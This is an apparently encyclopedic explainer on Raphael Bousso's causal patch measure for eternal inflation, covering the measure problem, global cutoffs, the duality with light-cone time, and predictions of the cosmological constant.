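# Bousso's causal patch measure and observation selection in cosmology

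## Why an infinite universe needs a rule for counting observers

The causal patch measure, proposed by the physicist Raphael Bousso in 2006, is a rule for calculating probabilities in a universe so large that every possible event happens infinitely many times. To apply it, one follows the path of a single idealised object through spacetime and counts only the events that could send a signal to the end of that path. The proposal is one answer to the measure problem. A theory in which everything happens infinitely often gives no probabilities until someone adds a rule, called a measure, for comparing the infinities. The problem arises from inflation, the leading account of the very early universe.

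### Inflation that never ends everywhere

Inflation is a burst of accelerating expansion that came before the hot, dense phase most people picture as the big bang. Guth sets out the case for it in *Eternal inflation and its implications*. The visible universe contains about 10⁹⁰ particles, and exponential growth is by far the easiest way to get such a large number from modest ones. The cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe, has the same intensity in every direction to one part in 100,000. Without inflation, signals would have had to travel at about 100 times the speed of light to even it out in time. Guth, who helped found the theory, calls the evidence "very solid", but only a narrow majority of physicists supported inflation in the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026).

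An inflating region is in a state of high energy density called a false vacuum. A false vacuum decays at random, as a radioactive substance does, but it also grows exponentially, and in any workable model it grows much faster than it decays. In Guth's one-dimensional illustration, a stretch of false vacuum triples in length while a third of it decays, leaving two stretches as long as the original. The number of stretches doubles with each such interval, reaching 1,024 after ten. Each decayed part becomes a local universe with its own hot beginning, which Guth calls a pocket universe. This process is called eternal inflation because the accelerated expansion ends in some regions but never everywhere, and it therefore produces infinitely many regions like ours.

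Models with no long-lived false vacuum can behave the same way. In these models, a field slowly rolls down an energy slope while quantum fluctuations push it up or down. During one characteristic expansion time, a region grows about 20-fold in volume and breaks up into 20 independent regions. If the chance that the field jumps uphill in a given region exceeds 1 in 20, the number of inflating regions grows. Guth considers this argument less rigorous than the first, but still believes it.

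Pocket universes can differ from one another. A vacuum here means a stable or long-lived state of empty space, with its own particle physics and energy density. String theory admits as many as 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua, according to Bousso, Harnik and colleagues in *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle*. One vacuum turns into another by quantum tunnelling, the process that occasionally lets a particle through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, compares this transition to boiling water. A bubble of the new vacuum appears at random and grows into the old one, which keeps expanding outside the bubble.

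A bubble's future depends on the energy inside it. *A measure of the multiverse* explains that if the energy is positive, the interior can also inflate and further bubbles form within it, while a bubble with negative energy soon ends in a singularity. Vilenkin calls negative-energy vacua terminal. Other physicists extend the term to vacua with zero energy density, which also never decay back into inflating ones.

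There are infinitely many bubbles of every kind that tunnelling can reach, and the space inside each bubble is also infinite. A bubble that contains any observers therefore contains infinitely many. In Guth's words, "anything that can happen will happen", and it will happen an infinite number of times.

### Infinity divided by infinity

Suppose a physicist is about to make a measurement with two possible outcomes, A and B. The natural way to get the odds is to consider all observers who have seen exactly what the physicist has seen, and divide the number who will find A by the number who will find B. Both numbers are infinite, so the ratio has no definite value. *Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* (2020) states the measure problem in this form.

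*Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) points out that counting an infinite set in sequence gives a unique answer for any one ordering, but a different ordering can give a different answer. The fraction of whole numbers that are odd is an example. If the numbers are listed in the usual order (1, 2, 3, 4, and so on), the fraction of odd entries approaches 1/2 as the list gets longer. If two odd numbers are listed before each even number (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, and so on), the fraction approaches 2/3. Both lists include every whole number exactly once, because neither the odd numbers nor the even numbers ever run out.

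Vilenkin grants that the usual order is arguably the right one for whole numbers, and would like to find an equally natural order for pocket universes. Relativity does not always define the order in which they formed, which would be the obvious choice. When two pocket universes form separately in the same false vacuum, neither can send a signal to the other's starting point. There is then no fact about which came first, and different observers will put different ones first. Ordering them by time requires choosing what counts as "the same time" across the whole of spacetime, and no choice is preferred in general relativity.

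### Cutoffs in global time

The oldest family of measures makes such a choice by counting only events that occur before a cutoff. *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) describes the procedure. It starts with a patch of inflating space and follows a dense set of freely falling paths from it into the future, with a clock on each path. Each path stops when its clock reads some value t, and the stopping points form a surface. The measure counts the events of type A and of type B that lie before this surface, and both counts are finite. The relative probability of A and B is the value that the ratio of the counts approaches as t grows without limit. The surface is the cutoff, and it is called global because it cuts across many pocket universes.

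The answer depends on the clock used to set the cutoff, but not on the starting patch, at least if every inflating vacuum can eventually turn into every other. Making the cutoff later does not remove the dependence on the clock, because the number of pocket universes grows exponentially. At any moment, most of the volume is in pockets that have just formed, close to the cutoff surface. A small change in the surface's shape therefore changes what gets counted, however late the cutoff is.

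Cosmologists have mostly studied two clocks, proper time and scale-factor time. Proper time is what an ordinary clock would show if it travelled along the path. Scale-factor time advances by one unit whenever the space around the path has stretched by a factor of e, about 2.7, in each direction. De Simone and colleagues compared the two clocks using the temperature of the microwave background, which falls as a universe ages. We measure 2.73 degrees above absolute zero, while observers who evolved a billion years faster than we did would measure 2.9.

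With the proper-time clock, the fastest-inflating vacuum anywhere sets the growth rate for everything. An extra billion years before the cutoff therefore allows an enormous number of additional pocket universes to form. If that vacuum inflates at about the highest rate that current physics can describe, the early observers have e raised to the power 10⁶⁰ times more volume available. Unless evolution at that speed is improbable by a comparable factor, nearly everyone should see the hotter sky. Guth argues on similar grounds that almost certainly no civilisation in the visible universe is even one second more advanced than ours. Physicists call this the youngness paradox, and *Properties of the scale factor measure* (2008) treats the proper-time cutoff as ruled out, whatever the underlying theory turns out to be.

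With the scale-factor clock, the same comparison gives observers like us about 0.8 times the volume available to the early observers. The two calculations use the same vacua, bubbles and observers, and differ only in how they label time.

Physicists have made progress on the measure problem mainly by eliminating measures that make bad predictions. Freivogel (2011), in *Making predictions in the multiverse*, reports that conflicts with observation had removed a number of candidates and left a few in contention. Some of these are global, while others, including Bousso's, are local and count events only around a single path. Elimination has not left a single measure, and Janssen still describes the problem as unsolved in 2026. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) says the problem "has not been fully solved" but that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. However, that paper's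 own model has only one final vacuum, which makes the problem milder than it is with 10⁵⁰⁰. Some physicists prefer not to count events at all. Nomura and Ugajin (2026), in *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, take probabilities directly from quantum mechanics, conditioned on what an observer has already seen. A region like Bousso's can appear in their scheme, but only to specify the observation.

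### Weinberg's bound

Observers do not arise everywhere, which affects what they can expect to see. The standard example is the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space. Its observed value is about 1.25 × 10⁻¹²³ in Planck units, the natural units of a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. According to Bousso and colleagues, this is at least 55 orders of magnitude below the value expected from the standard model of particle physics.

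In 1987, eleven years before astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the physicist Steven Weinberg asked how large the constant could be without preventing galaxies from forming. Galaxies begin as patches of matter slightly denser than their surroundings, which gravity pulls together. Matter thins out as space expands, but the density of vacuum energy stays the same, so vacuum energy eventually dominates. Space then expands ever faster, and patches that have not yet collapsed never will. If the constant is too large, this happens before any galaxies form. Without galaxies there would be no stars or planets, and presumably nobody to measure the constant. Observation selection means that some values may be common in the universe at large but have no one there to observe them.

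*Cosmology and Gravitation* (2015) gives the upper limit on the density of vacuum energy as π²/3 times today's matter density times (1 + z)³, where z is the redshift at which galaxies formed. The universe has stretched by a factor of 1 + z since then, and matter has thinned out by the cube of that factor. Weinberg took z to be 4.5, when matter was about 166 times denser than now. Multiplying by π²/3, or about 3.3, gives a limit of about 550 times the present matter density.

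A negative cosmological constant makes the universe collapse again, and the larger its magnitude, the sooner the collapse. If observers need several billion years to appear, the constant cannot be much below minus the present matter density. Weinberg therefore put the ratio of vacuum energy to matter between −1 and 550.

Astronomers later found dwarf galaxies at redshifts near 10. If galaxies could form so early, a larger cosmological constant would not have stopped them, and the upper limit on the ratio of vacuum energy density to matter density rises to about 5,000, according to Bousso and colleagues. The observed ratio is about 2.3.

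### Prior probability times weight

Weinberg's argument is a special case of a general recipe. In the form that Vilenkin gives, the probability of observing a particular vacuum is proportional to two factors. The prior probability says how often the vacuum occurs, before anyone asks about observers. The weight says how many observations to expect in it. In symbols, with a sum over all vacua k to make the probabilities add up to one:

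P(j) = p(j) w(j) / Σₖ p(k) w(k)

Suppose there are only two vacua. The first has a prior probability of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and the second has a prior of 0.1 and a weight of 27. Multiplying each prior by its weight gives 0.9 and 2.7, so a random observation comes from the second vacuum three times out of four, even though it is much rarer.

For the cosmological constant, Weinberg's reasoning amounts to a flat prior and a weight of 1 where galaxies can form and 0 elsewhere. *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* (2024) justifies the flat prior on the grounds that zero is not a special value in the fundamental theory, so any smooth prior will look constant across the very narrow range near zero that matters here. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since the dynamics of eternal inflation could favour some vacua over their neighbours.

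Every value in the allowed range is then equally likely. Among positive values, the chance of a ratio as low as 2.3 is about 1 in 240 with Weinberg's original limit, and about 1 in 2,200 with the later one. Odds of 1 in 2,200 are poor for a prediction, although the bound removes nearly all of the original discrepancy and Janssen would forgive an error of two orders of magnitude out of 120. Much of the later work on the cosmological constant, with Bousso's rule and with others, is an attempt to improve these odds.

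The natural improvement is to replace the on-off weight with the number of observers, which should start to fall well before galaxies disappear altogether. This brings back the measure problem, because every vacuum that has observers has infinitely many, so the weight needs a cutoff just as the prior does. Several physicists have tried counting observers per baryon (a particle of ordinary matter, such as a proton). Bousso and colleagues object that if there are infinitely many baryons, it is unclear why the efficiency of turning them into observers should matter. They add that a vacuum with different particle physics may contain nothing that could be called a baryon.

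### Typicality

Weinberg's bound only limits which values of the cosmological constant somebody could observe. To work out which value we should expect to observe, we also have to assume typicality, which means reasoning as if we were a random member of some class of observers.

The philosopher Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, argues that theories of very large universes need something like a rule for counting observers. He compares a theory on which the microwave background has a temperature of 2.7 degrees with one on which it has a temperature of 3.1. Both describe a universe so vast that every possible observation occurs somewhere, if only because random fluctuations occasionally produce a brain with the relevant experience. The probability that someone observes 2.7 degrees is therefore practically one on either theory. By Bayes's theorem, evidence that is equally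 likely on two theories cannot favour one over the other, so without such a rule our measurements would not help us determine the background's temperature.

Counting only accurate observations does not help, because the same fluctuations that produce deluded observers also produce, much more rarely, a working instrument and someone to read it.

Bostrom's solution is to state the evidence more fully. We know that we observe 2.7 degrees, not just that someone does. Nearly all observers get that reading under the first theory, and hardly any do under the second. If we reason as though we were drawn at random from all observers, the reading strongly favours the first theory, as astronomers would expect. Which observers belong in the class is a harder question that Bostrom leaves open in that paper, and the disputes over it bear directly on Bousso's proposal.

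Bostrom also assumes, for simplicity, that the number of observers is finite. An eternally inflating universe has infinitely many, and the probabilities for a random draw from an infinite class are undefined until a measure is chosen. To make a prediction, a cosmologist therefore has to both assume typicality and choose a measure, and if the prediction fails, either may be wrong.

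## How the causal patch measure works and the theoretical case for it

In *Holographic probabilities in eternal inflation*, Bousso obtains both factors of the recipe, prior probability and weight, from the surroundings of a single worldline, the path of an idealised object through spacetime. The calculation doesn't need to define "the same time" across the whole universe, so it avoids the ambiguity that affects global cutoffs.

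### Following one worldline

The worldline begins in some inflating vacuum. Eventually a bubble of another vacuum engulfs it, and that vacuum may decay in turn. This continues until the worldline enters a terminal vacuum, which it never leaves. Bousso makes the prior probability of each vacuum proportional to the expected number of times the worldline enters it.

The raw material is a table of decay rates. Let κᵢⱼ be the chance per unit of time that a worldline in vacuum j passes into vacuum i. Dividing by the total decay rate of j gives the relative probability that i comes next:

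ηᵢⱼ = κᵢⱼ / Σₖ κₖⱼ

The weight of a route through the vacua is the product of the η values of its steps. Adding the weights of all routes from the starting vacuum to vacuum i gives a raw score Pᵢ, the expected number of entries into that vacuum. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the prior probability pᵢ.

Bousso gives an example with three vacua. A can decay only to B. B decays to the terminal vacuum Z with probability 1 − ε, or jumps back up to A with probability ε. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the worldline starts in A. It must enter B at least once. It returns to A and enters B again with probability 0.1, does so at least twice with probability 0.01, and so on. The expected number of entries into B is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …, or about 1.11. The expected number of returns to A is about 0.11, and every worldline enters Z exactly once.

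| Vacuum | Entries, starting in A | Prior probability | Entries, starting in B | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| B | 1.11 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Z | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

A matrix equation does the same job for any number of vacua. Let P⁰ list the probabilities of starting in each vacuum. Multiplying by η moves the worldline on by one decay, so P = ηP⁰ + η²P⁰ + η³P⁰ + …, which rearranges to

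(1 − η)P = ηP⁰

If there are no terminal vacua, the worldline keeps passing from one vacuum to another forever and the sum is infinite. In that case, Bousso ends each route when it first returns to its starting vacuum. Doing this does not change the probabilities when terminal vacua exist.

The formula counts the starting vacuum only if the worldline returns to it. Salem (2011), in *Bubble collisions and measures of the multiverse*, gives a version that also counts the start as an entry. For a worldline that starts in A, this would change the probabilities to about 0.34, 0.34 and 0.31 but leave the odds between B and Z unchanged.

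The measure counts how often the worldline enters a vacuum, not how long it stays there. Halving both of B's decay rates would double the time the worldline spends in B without changing η or the probabilities. Bousso's reason is that complex things such as observers arise between a bubble's formation and the time its contents settle into equilibrium. Most vacua last exponentially longer than that, so weighting them by duration would mostly count time when they are empty.

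The second step is to multiply each vacuum's prior probability by its weight, which counts only observations near the worldline. The 2006 paper estimates the number of observations from the entropy that matter produces, but the measure works with any model of observers.

### The patch and the diamond

"Near the worldline" can mean either of two regions. One is the causal patch, the region from which a signal can reach the worldline before the worldline ends, going back to some starting surface. Its edge is an event horizon, and light from beyond it never reaches the worldline. With the observed cosmological constant, the horizon eventually settles about 17 billion light-years away.

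The causal diamond is smaller than the causal patch. It contains only events that can send a signal to the worldline's endpoint and receive one from an early point on the worldline. In *The Entropic Landscape*, Bousso and Harnik (2010) choose the early point where inflation ends in the region and its energy turns into hot matter. They admit that this moment is not defined sharply enough for a general measure.

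Authors often use the two names interchangeably. Salem discusses both regions as the "causal patch measure", while Freivogel calls the measure the causal diamond cutoff. This is harmless for many purposes, because the diamond's extra condition mainly removes very early events, but it matters when early events are numerous. Bousso and Harnik find that, in our universe, the microwave background dominates entropy production in the patch, whereas dust warmed by starlight does so in the diamond.

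### The argument from black holes

Bousso's reason for focusing on what a single worldline can access comes from black holes. A black hole evaporates by giving off radiation, and quantum mechanics implies that this radiation must carry away the information about whatever fell in. But general relativity implies that nothing special happens to an object as it crosses the horizon of a large black hole, so the object carries its information inside. A description that covers both the inside and the outside therefore contains the same quantum information twice, and quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state.

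In 1993 Leonard Susskind, Lárus Thorlacius and John Uglum proposed a solution called black-hole complementarity. An observer who stays outside can examine the radiation, and one who falls in can examine the original object, but no single observer can see both copies. Someone who jumped in after collecting enough radiation would arrive too late, because the original would already have hit the singularity. The contradiction appears only in a description that no observer could check, so physicists can avoid it by describing one observer's accessible region at a time.

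Accelerating expansion also separates regions permanently, and eternal inflation produces its infinities by creating ever more regions that are out of contact. Freivogel suggests by analogy that these infinities are "figments of our semiclassical imaginations", meaning that they come from using an approximate theory of gravity where it does not apply. Bousso thinks the global picture is even harder to justify here than for black holes, because an observer outside a black hole can at least calculate the interior from the initial conditions, while nobody inside an inflating universe can predict where distant bubbles will form.

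Bousso later described some of the analogy's limits. According to one strong reading of complementarity, an observer's region contains, in scrambled form, all the information about what lies behind the horizon. In *Complementarity in the Multiverse*, Bousso (2009) doubts that this is true in cosmology, because the interior of a small black hole could hardly encode a large distant galaxy. He also describes the copying as a very subtle quantum effect, which need not make the global picture useless for other purposes.

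The black-hole argument gives a reason not to describe more than one patch at once, but it does not show that probabilities should be weighted by the number of observers inside a patch. Counting only the observers in a narrow tube around the worldline would avoid duplicated information just as well, and cosmologists have studied this measure under the name "fat geodesic". Freivogel considers the tube less well motivated by black holes than the full patch, but this is a judgement about naturalness and does not follow from the paradox.

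### Why extra inflation earns no extra weight

Restricting the count to one patch prevents a vacuum from gaining enormous weight through slightly more inflation. After a bubble forms, its interior may inflate further. If this stretches space by a factor of e in each direction 60 times over, the volume grows by e¹⁸⁰, or about 10⁷⁸. From a global viewpoint, it seems natural to weight a vacuum by all that volume, because more volume means more galaxies. A vacuum with 66 such stretchings would then get about 66 million times the weight of one with 60.

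In 2005 Brian Feldstein, Lawrence Hall and Taizan Watari showed that this leads to a paradox about density perturbations, the slight unevenness in the early universe from which galaxies grew. The properties of the field that drives inflation determine both how long inflation lasts and how large the perturbations are. If those properties vary between vacua, the exponential weighting by volume favours perturbations closer and closer to one extreme, until observers become exponentially rare. We should therefore find ourselves at the edge of what observers can tolerate, in a universe where galaxies like ours are extremely unlikely, whereas they are actually fairly typical.

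Under Bousso's measure, the extra volume produced by longer inflation adds almost no weight, because nearly all of it lies beyond the event horizon. Some inflation still increases the weight. Space in a new bubble is strongly curved, and if curvature dominates early, matter thins out before it can form much structure. Inflation delays the time when curvature dominates. Once that time is as late as the time when the cosmological constant begins to dominate, further inflation adds nothing to the weight.

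Salem notes that the paradox might not arise, because the number of observers could depend on the inflationary field in some other way that cancels the effect of weighting by volume. This would have to happen for every such parameter, which he thinks very unlikely in a large landscape of vacua. The fat geodesic and scale-factor cutoff measures avoid the paradox as well as the causal patch does, so it counts against weighting by volume but does not favour Bousso's measure over these two.

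### The choice of starting vacuum

The causal patch measure, as Bousso first defined it, gives no definite prediction until someone specifies the starting vacuum. In the worked example, B has a prior probability of 0.50 if the worldline starts in A and 0.09 if it starts in B. Critics regard this dependence on the starting vacuum as a serious weakness. Predictions from global cutoffs generally don't depend on how the universe began, because the proportions of late events settle into a fixed pattern.

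Bousso replies in the 2006 paper that neither observation nor theory gives us grounds to demand that the starting point be irrelevant. How the universe began is a separate problem that a measure does not have to solve. Freivogel makes the stronger claim that if the causal picture is right, the late-time pattern is an artefact of the same global description that produced the infinities.

How much the start matters in practice depends on which starts are likely. In *Landscape Predictions from Cosmological Vacuum Selection* (2007), Bousso and Yang simulated a simplified string landscape in which 250 whole numbers specify each vacuum and a typical decay changes one of them by one. High-energy vacua far outnumber low-energy ones, so they assumed a high-energy start. They ran 1,000 chains of decays from each of a series of starting energies. Above a certain starting energy, further increases no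 longer changed which low-energy vacua the chains reached.

The decay chains could reach only about 10⁸⁰ of the model's about 10¹²¹ vacua with a positive cosmological constant no larger than the observed one. That was still plenty, but in a smaller model the same restriction left no vacuum with a small enough constant, so a measure of this kind can rule out a proposed landscape.

If the universe began in one particular vacuum, the vacua it reached would clearly reflect that origin. Bousso and Yang comment, "This is as it should be." Their reply is logically reasonable, since many physical processes depend on their starting conditions. But the measure's predictions then depend on a theory of initial conditions that physicists do not yet have.

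### Light-cone time

Two years later, a global cutoff supplied a starting vacuum. The idea behind this cutoff comes from the best-understood quantum theory of gravity, which covers spaces with a negative cosmological constant. In such a space, a theory without gravity on the outer boundary is equivalent to the theory with gravity inside. Ignoring boundary details below a certain size cuts off the interior at a finite distance. Jaume Garriga and Vilenkin suggested that an eternally inflating universe has a similar description on its boundary in the infinite future. Ignoring fine details there would cut off the universe at a late time.

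Bousso's version uses the future light cone of an event, the region that signals from the event can reach. Start with a dense set of freely falling worldlines on some initial surface. For an event Q, let π(Q) be the share of them that eventually enter Q's future light cone, measured in units of one horizon-sized region on the initial surface. The light-cone time of Q is

t(Q) = −⅓ log π(Q)

The future light cone of a later event covers a smaller part of the future boundary, so fewer worldlines enter it and t is larger. In an empty, steadily inflating vacuum, t advances at the same rate as scale-factor time. The measure uses t as its time variable and otherwise works like any other global cutoff.

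### Why the two measures agree

Bousso and Yang (2009), in *Global-Local Duality in Eternal Inflation*, proved that this global measure gives the same relative probabilities as the causal patch, provided that the patch starts in the longest-lived inflating vacuum. The proof uses the fact that an event Q lies in the causal patch of a worldline exactly when the worldline enters Q's future light cone, since both conditions mean that a signal from Q can reach the worldline.

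If every worldline in the dense set has its own patch, the share of patches that contain Q equals the share of worldlines that enter Q's light cone, which is e⁻³ᵗ by definition. Averaging over patches therefore gives an event at time t a weight of e⁻³ᵗ, whereas the global measure counts every event before the cutoff equally.

This looks like a disagreement, since the patches discount late events so heavily. But at late times the number of events of every type grows at the same exponential rate. If N(I) is the relative abundance of events of type I, their number by time t is N(I)eᵞᵗ, with the same γ for every type. Adding up the patch weights from a late starting time t₀ gives

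P(I) ∝ ∫ γ N(I) eᵞᵗ e⁻³ᵗ dt = N(I) × γ e^(−(3−γ)t₀) / (3 − γ)

The last factor does not depend on the type of event, so it cancels from every ratio. If events of type A are twice as common as events of type B under the global cutoff, they are also twice as common in the average patch. The integral is finite only if γ is less than 3. Terminal vacua ensure this by steadily removing a little of the inflating volume.

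The late starting time explains the condition about the first vacuum. At late light-cone times, the longest-lived vacuum fills almost all horizon-sized regions, so almost every patch begins in it. *The Multiverse Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2011) repeats the condition and states that the exact agreement fails with any other start.

### How much the equivalence supports

Bousso found the agreement encouraging because the two measures had different origins, one in black holes and the other in the boundary description of gravity. The proof also answers the complaint about initial conditions, if one accepts the initial conditions it requires. Bousso and Yang cautioned that they had shown that the two cutoffs give the same measure, "not that they yield the correct measure".

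The existence of a global partner turned out to be weak evidence for a measure, because a failed measure can have a partner as easily as a successful one. In 2009 Bousso and Yang remarked that the two global cutoffs still considered viable both had local partners, while nobody knew of a natural one for the proper-time cutoff, which the youngness paradox had ruled out. Bousso and Mainemer Katz (2012) found one in *New Local Duals in Eternal Inflation*. They showed that any global cutoff repeats itself at late times in a way that yields an equivalent local measure.

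The remaining claim is that this pair is better motivated than its rivals. The boundary argument supports that claim less decisively than it first appears to. Freivogel points out that different ways of ignoring fine detail on the boundary give different cutoffs inside, and nobody knows the boundary theory that would determine which one is correct. Garriga and Vilenkin's method can lead to the scale-factor cutoff instead. Vilenkin also objects that light-cone time suffers from "shadows of the future", because the time assigned to an event depends on what happens after it.

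Bousso, Freivogel and two colleagues later tried to make the definition more rigorous. In *Boundary definition of a multiverse measure* (2010), they measured the size of each light cone directly on the future boundary, without the dense set of worldlines. They obtained the same probabilities, but only for a simplified universe with perfectly uniform bubbles that never collide.

The required starting vacuum creates its own problem. Bousso and Yang had considered a start dominated by the longest-lived vacuum in their 2007 paper, because their measure then reproduces a rival one. They called this start "very unnatural" and argued that it would ruin the rival's predictions. A very long-lived vacuum tends to have low energy, so its ordinary decays lead almost at once to terminal vacua. To reach the rest of the landscape, the worldline must first jump to a higher energy, which is exponentially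 unlikely. A few vacua therefore receive nearly all the probability, so few that probably none of them has a cosmological constant as small as ours.

In 2009, Bousso and Yang listed this uneven spread as a possible problem for both the causal patch and the equivalent light-cone time measure. They cited calculations in which it disappears for some reasonable choices of parameters, but left open whether string theory has such parameters. A defender of the causal patch can avoid the problem by assuming that the patch starts at high energy, but then the exact agreement with light-cone time is lost and a separate theory of how the universe began is needed.

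### Vacua where the argument breaks down

The proof also leaves out vacua with exactly zero energy density. A worldline that enters one can continue forever, and its patch can then contain infinitely many observations. The light-cone cutoff also fails for these vacua, because a whole infinite bubble falls below the cutoff at once. Bousso and Yang therefore exclude the interiors of these bubbles from their calculation. An infinity inside a single patch is awkward for the original argument, in which the infinities came from regions that are out of causal contact.

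Freivogel describes an alternative, the "census taker" cutoff, that uses these endless worldlines instead of discarding them. It counts every event that can send a signal to such a worldline before some time τ, then lets τ grow without limit. Whether the census includes us depends on the tension of the wall between our vacuum and the zero-energy one. If the tension is too high, the wall accelerates away from us and almost nothing in our region can send a signal through it. Freivogel finds it absurd that whether we are counted should depend on such a detail.

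Vacua with negative energy density pose a different problem. Their bubbles collapse after a finite time, so the counts are finite and the two measures still agree. But the boundary argument for light-cone time works best where inflation continues for ever, and a collapsing bubble ends in a singularity that no current theory describes. Bousso and Yang suggest that the sharp cutoff may need to be blurred in these bubbles, over a time comparable to the bubble's lifetime. Bousso and Harnik likewise call the causal patch's validity "questionable" wherever inflation does not continue for ever.

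## Does it predict the observed cosmological constant?

Weinberg's bound allows cosmological constants thousands of times larger than the observed one, which makes our value look unusually small. In 2007, Bousso and colleagues used the causal diamond to calculate which values observers should expect to measure. Their result agrees well with observation if only positive values are allowed, but much less well if negative values are included.

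### Counting observers by entropy

Nobody knows what life would require in a universe with different physics, so the 2007 calculation uses thermodynamics instead. Any observer needs free energy, meaning energy that can do useful work, and using it produces entropy. The causal entropic principle is the assumption that the number of observations is proportional to the entropy that matter produces inside the causal diamond. It excludes the enormous entropy that physicists assign to black holes and the cosmological horizon, because that entropy has no obvious connection with observers.

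When matter gives off radiation, the entropy produced is roughly the number of photons. A fixed amount of energy makes more photons at a lower temperature, since each carries less. About 10% of ordinary matter ends up in stars, and about 10% of that burns, releasing some 7 million electronvolts per particle. Dust greatly increases the entropy by absorbing about half of the starlight and giving it off again as infrared photons of about 0.02 electronvolts, more than 100 for each photon absorbed. This comes to more than a million infrared photons for every particle of ordinary matter in the universe.

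No other source inside the diamond produces as much entropy as dust heated by starlight. Matter falling into giant black holes releases at most about a sixth as much energy as stars do. Supernovae produce less than a tenth as much entropy as the dust, and the cooling of young galaxies produces less than a hundredth as much. Microwave background photons entered the diamond from outside, so they do not count as produced within it.

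The principle therefore favours universes with galaxies, stars and heavy elements, although it does not assume any of them. Without heavy elements, stars would still shine, but there would be no dust and entropy production would fall about 100-fold. The link between entropy and observers is still an assumption, since lifeless dust produces nearly all of the entropy. But Bousso and colleagues say that more conventional ways of counting observers inside the diamond would have given much the same answer, so the prediction depends mainly on the choice of the diamond.

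### How the diamond picks out a value

Suppose first that matter produced entropy at a constant rate. The weight of a vacuum would then depend only on how much matter its diamond contains, and for how long. Both are set by the time

t_Λ = √(3 / 8πρ_Λ)

which is roughly when vacuum energy takes over the expansion. In our universe, t_Λ is 16.7 billion years. The diamond is narrow at first, because signals from its early point have not travelled far. It contains the most matter at about 0.23 t_Λ, and after t_Λ the accelerating expansion carries nearly all of that matter out across the horizon. The maximum amount of matter is proportional to t_Λ, and so is the time for which the diamond holds it. The weight is therefore proportional to t_Λ², which means that it is proportional to 1/ρ_Λ.

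The prior probability has the opposite effect. Vacua are equally common at every small value of ρ_Λ, so there are ten times as many between 10⁻¹²² and 10⁻¹²¹ as between 10⁻¹²³ and 10⁻¹²². The prior for each factor of ten is proportional to ρ_Λ, and multiplying it by the weight gives

dP / d(log ρ_Λ) ∝ ρ_Λ × (1/ρ_Λ) = constant

Vacua with a small cosmological constant are rare, but their larger causal diamonds exactly offset their rarity, so a value near 10⁻¹²³ is as likely as one near 10⁻¹²¹.

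In reality, entropy production rises and falls with the stars, and this picks out a value. If the constant is much larger than ours, the diamond has almost emptied before most stars shine. If it is much smaller, the diamond is still narrow when most stars shine, so it captures hardly any more entropy, while such vacua are rarer. The probability is highest when the diamond contains the most matter just as entropy production peaks:

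ρ_Λ ≈ 0.006 / t_peak²

In our universe, the diamond contains the most matter 3.9 billion years after the big bang. Entropy production peaks at 2.3 or 3.3 billion years, depending on which of two published star formation histories one uses. With the earlier peak, the median prediction is 5.6 × 10⁻¹²³, and the central 68% of the probability (the one-sigma range) runs from 0.42 to 58 × 10⁻¹²³. With the later peak, the median is 2.1 × 10⁻¹²³ and the range is 0.24 to 14 × 10⁻¹²³. The observed value, 1.25 × 10⁻¹²³, is well within both ranges.

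These ranges are wide, covering factors of about 140 and 60. The calculation shows that our value is unsurprising, but many other values would be too. It also explains why we live at a time when vacuum energy and matter have similar densities, since most entropy production in the diamond happens around then.

### The comparison with observers per baryon

The older method weights each vacuum by the number of observers per baryon, usually estimated from the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies. The result depends on how large a galaxy must be to support observers. Galaxies of 10⁷ solar masses exist, but those below about 10⁹ may not hold on to the heavy elements that supernovae make. A minimum of 10¹² would restrict observers to galaxies as large as ours, and Bousso and colleagues see no good reason for such a high minimum.

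| Method | Median prediction ÷ observed value | Position of the observed value |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the diamond, peak at 2.3 billion years | 4.5 | Within one sigma |
| Entropy in the diamond, peak at 3.3 billion years | 1.7 | Within one sigma |
| Observers per baryon, galaxies above 10⁷ solar masses | Nearly 1,000 | 3.5 sigma low |
| Observers per baryon, galaxies above 10⁹ solar masses | More than 100 | 2.9 sigma low |
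| Observers per baryon, galaxies above 10¹² solar masses | 22 | 1.8 sigma low |

The two methods differ because more vacua have large cosmological constants, and counting observers per baryon does not offset this until the constant is large enough to stop galaxies from forming. With the causal diamond, the loss of matter across the horizon lowers the weight at constants well below that value.

The 2007 calculation considered only positive values of the cosmological constant and held all other physics as it is in our universe. This is a fair first test, because failing on even this restricted set of universes would count against the theory. The calculation also assumed that dark energy is a cosmological constant, with a density that never changes, which fitted the measurements available at the time. If the density changed over time, the universe would expand differently and the diamond would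 have a different shape.

### Negative values

String theory has vacua with negative as well as positive energy density. Bousso and colleagues expected their principle to favour negative values somewhat, but not enough to make our positive value unlikely. Salem did the full calculation in *Negative vacuum energy densities and the causal diamond measure* (2009), counting only galaxies with about the same mass, density and age as the Milky Way to avoid including places where observers might not exist. In universes that eventually collapse, galaxies had to reach this age before the collapse began.

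The main calculation used the whole causal patch. Salem then repeated it with the smaller diamond.

| Region | Observers who measure more than we do, positive values only | Observers who measure more than we do, all values |
|---|---|---|
| Causal patch | 6% | 0.4% |
| Causal diamond | 11% | 2% |

Under the causal patch measure, 99.6% of observers in galaxies like ours would measure a smaller cosmological constant than we do, and most of them would find it negative. The result hardly depends on how long observers take to appear. Salem assumed they appear 5 billion years after their galaxy forms, but the figure is 98.7% with no delay and 99.7% with a delay of 10 billion years.

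This happens because a positive constant makes expansion accelerate, so light from distant matter never reaches the worldline. A negative constant slows the expansion and then reverses it, so light from more of the universe's matter can reach the worldline before the universe collapses. Salem's formulas imply that, for constants of equal size, the patch's radius in a young universe is about 1.7 times as large if the constant is negative, so the patch contains about five times as much matter.

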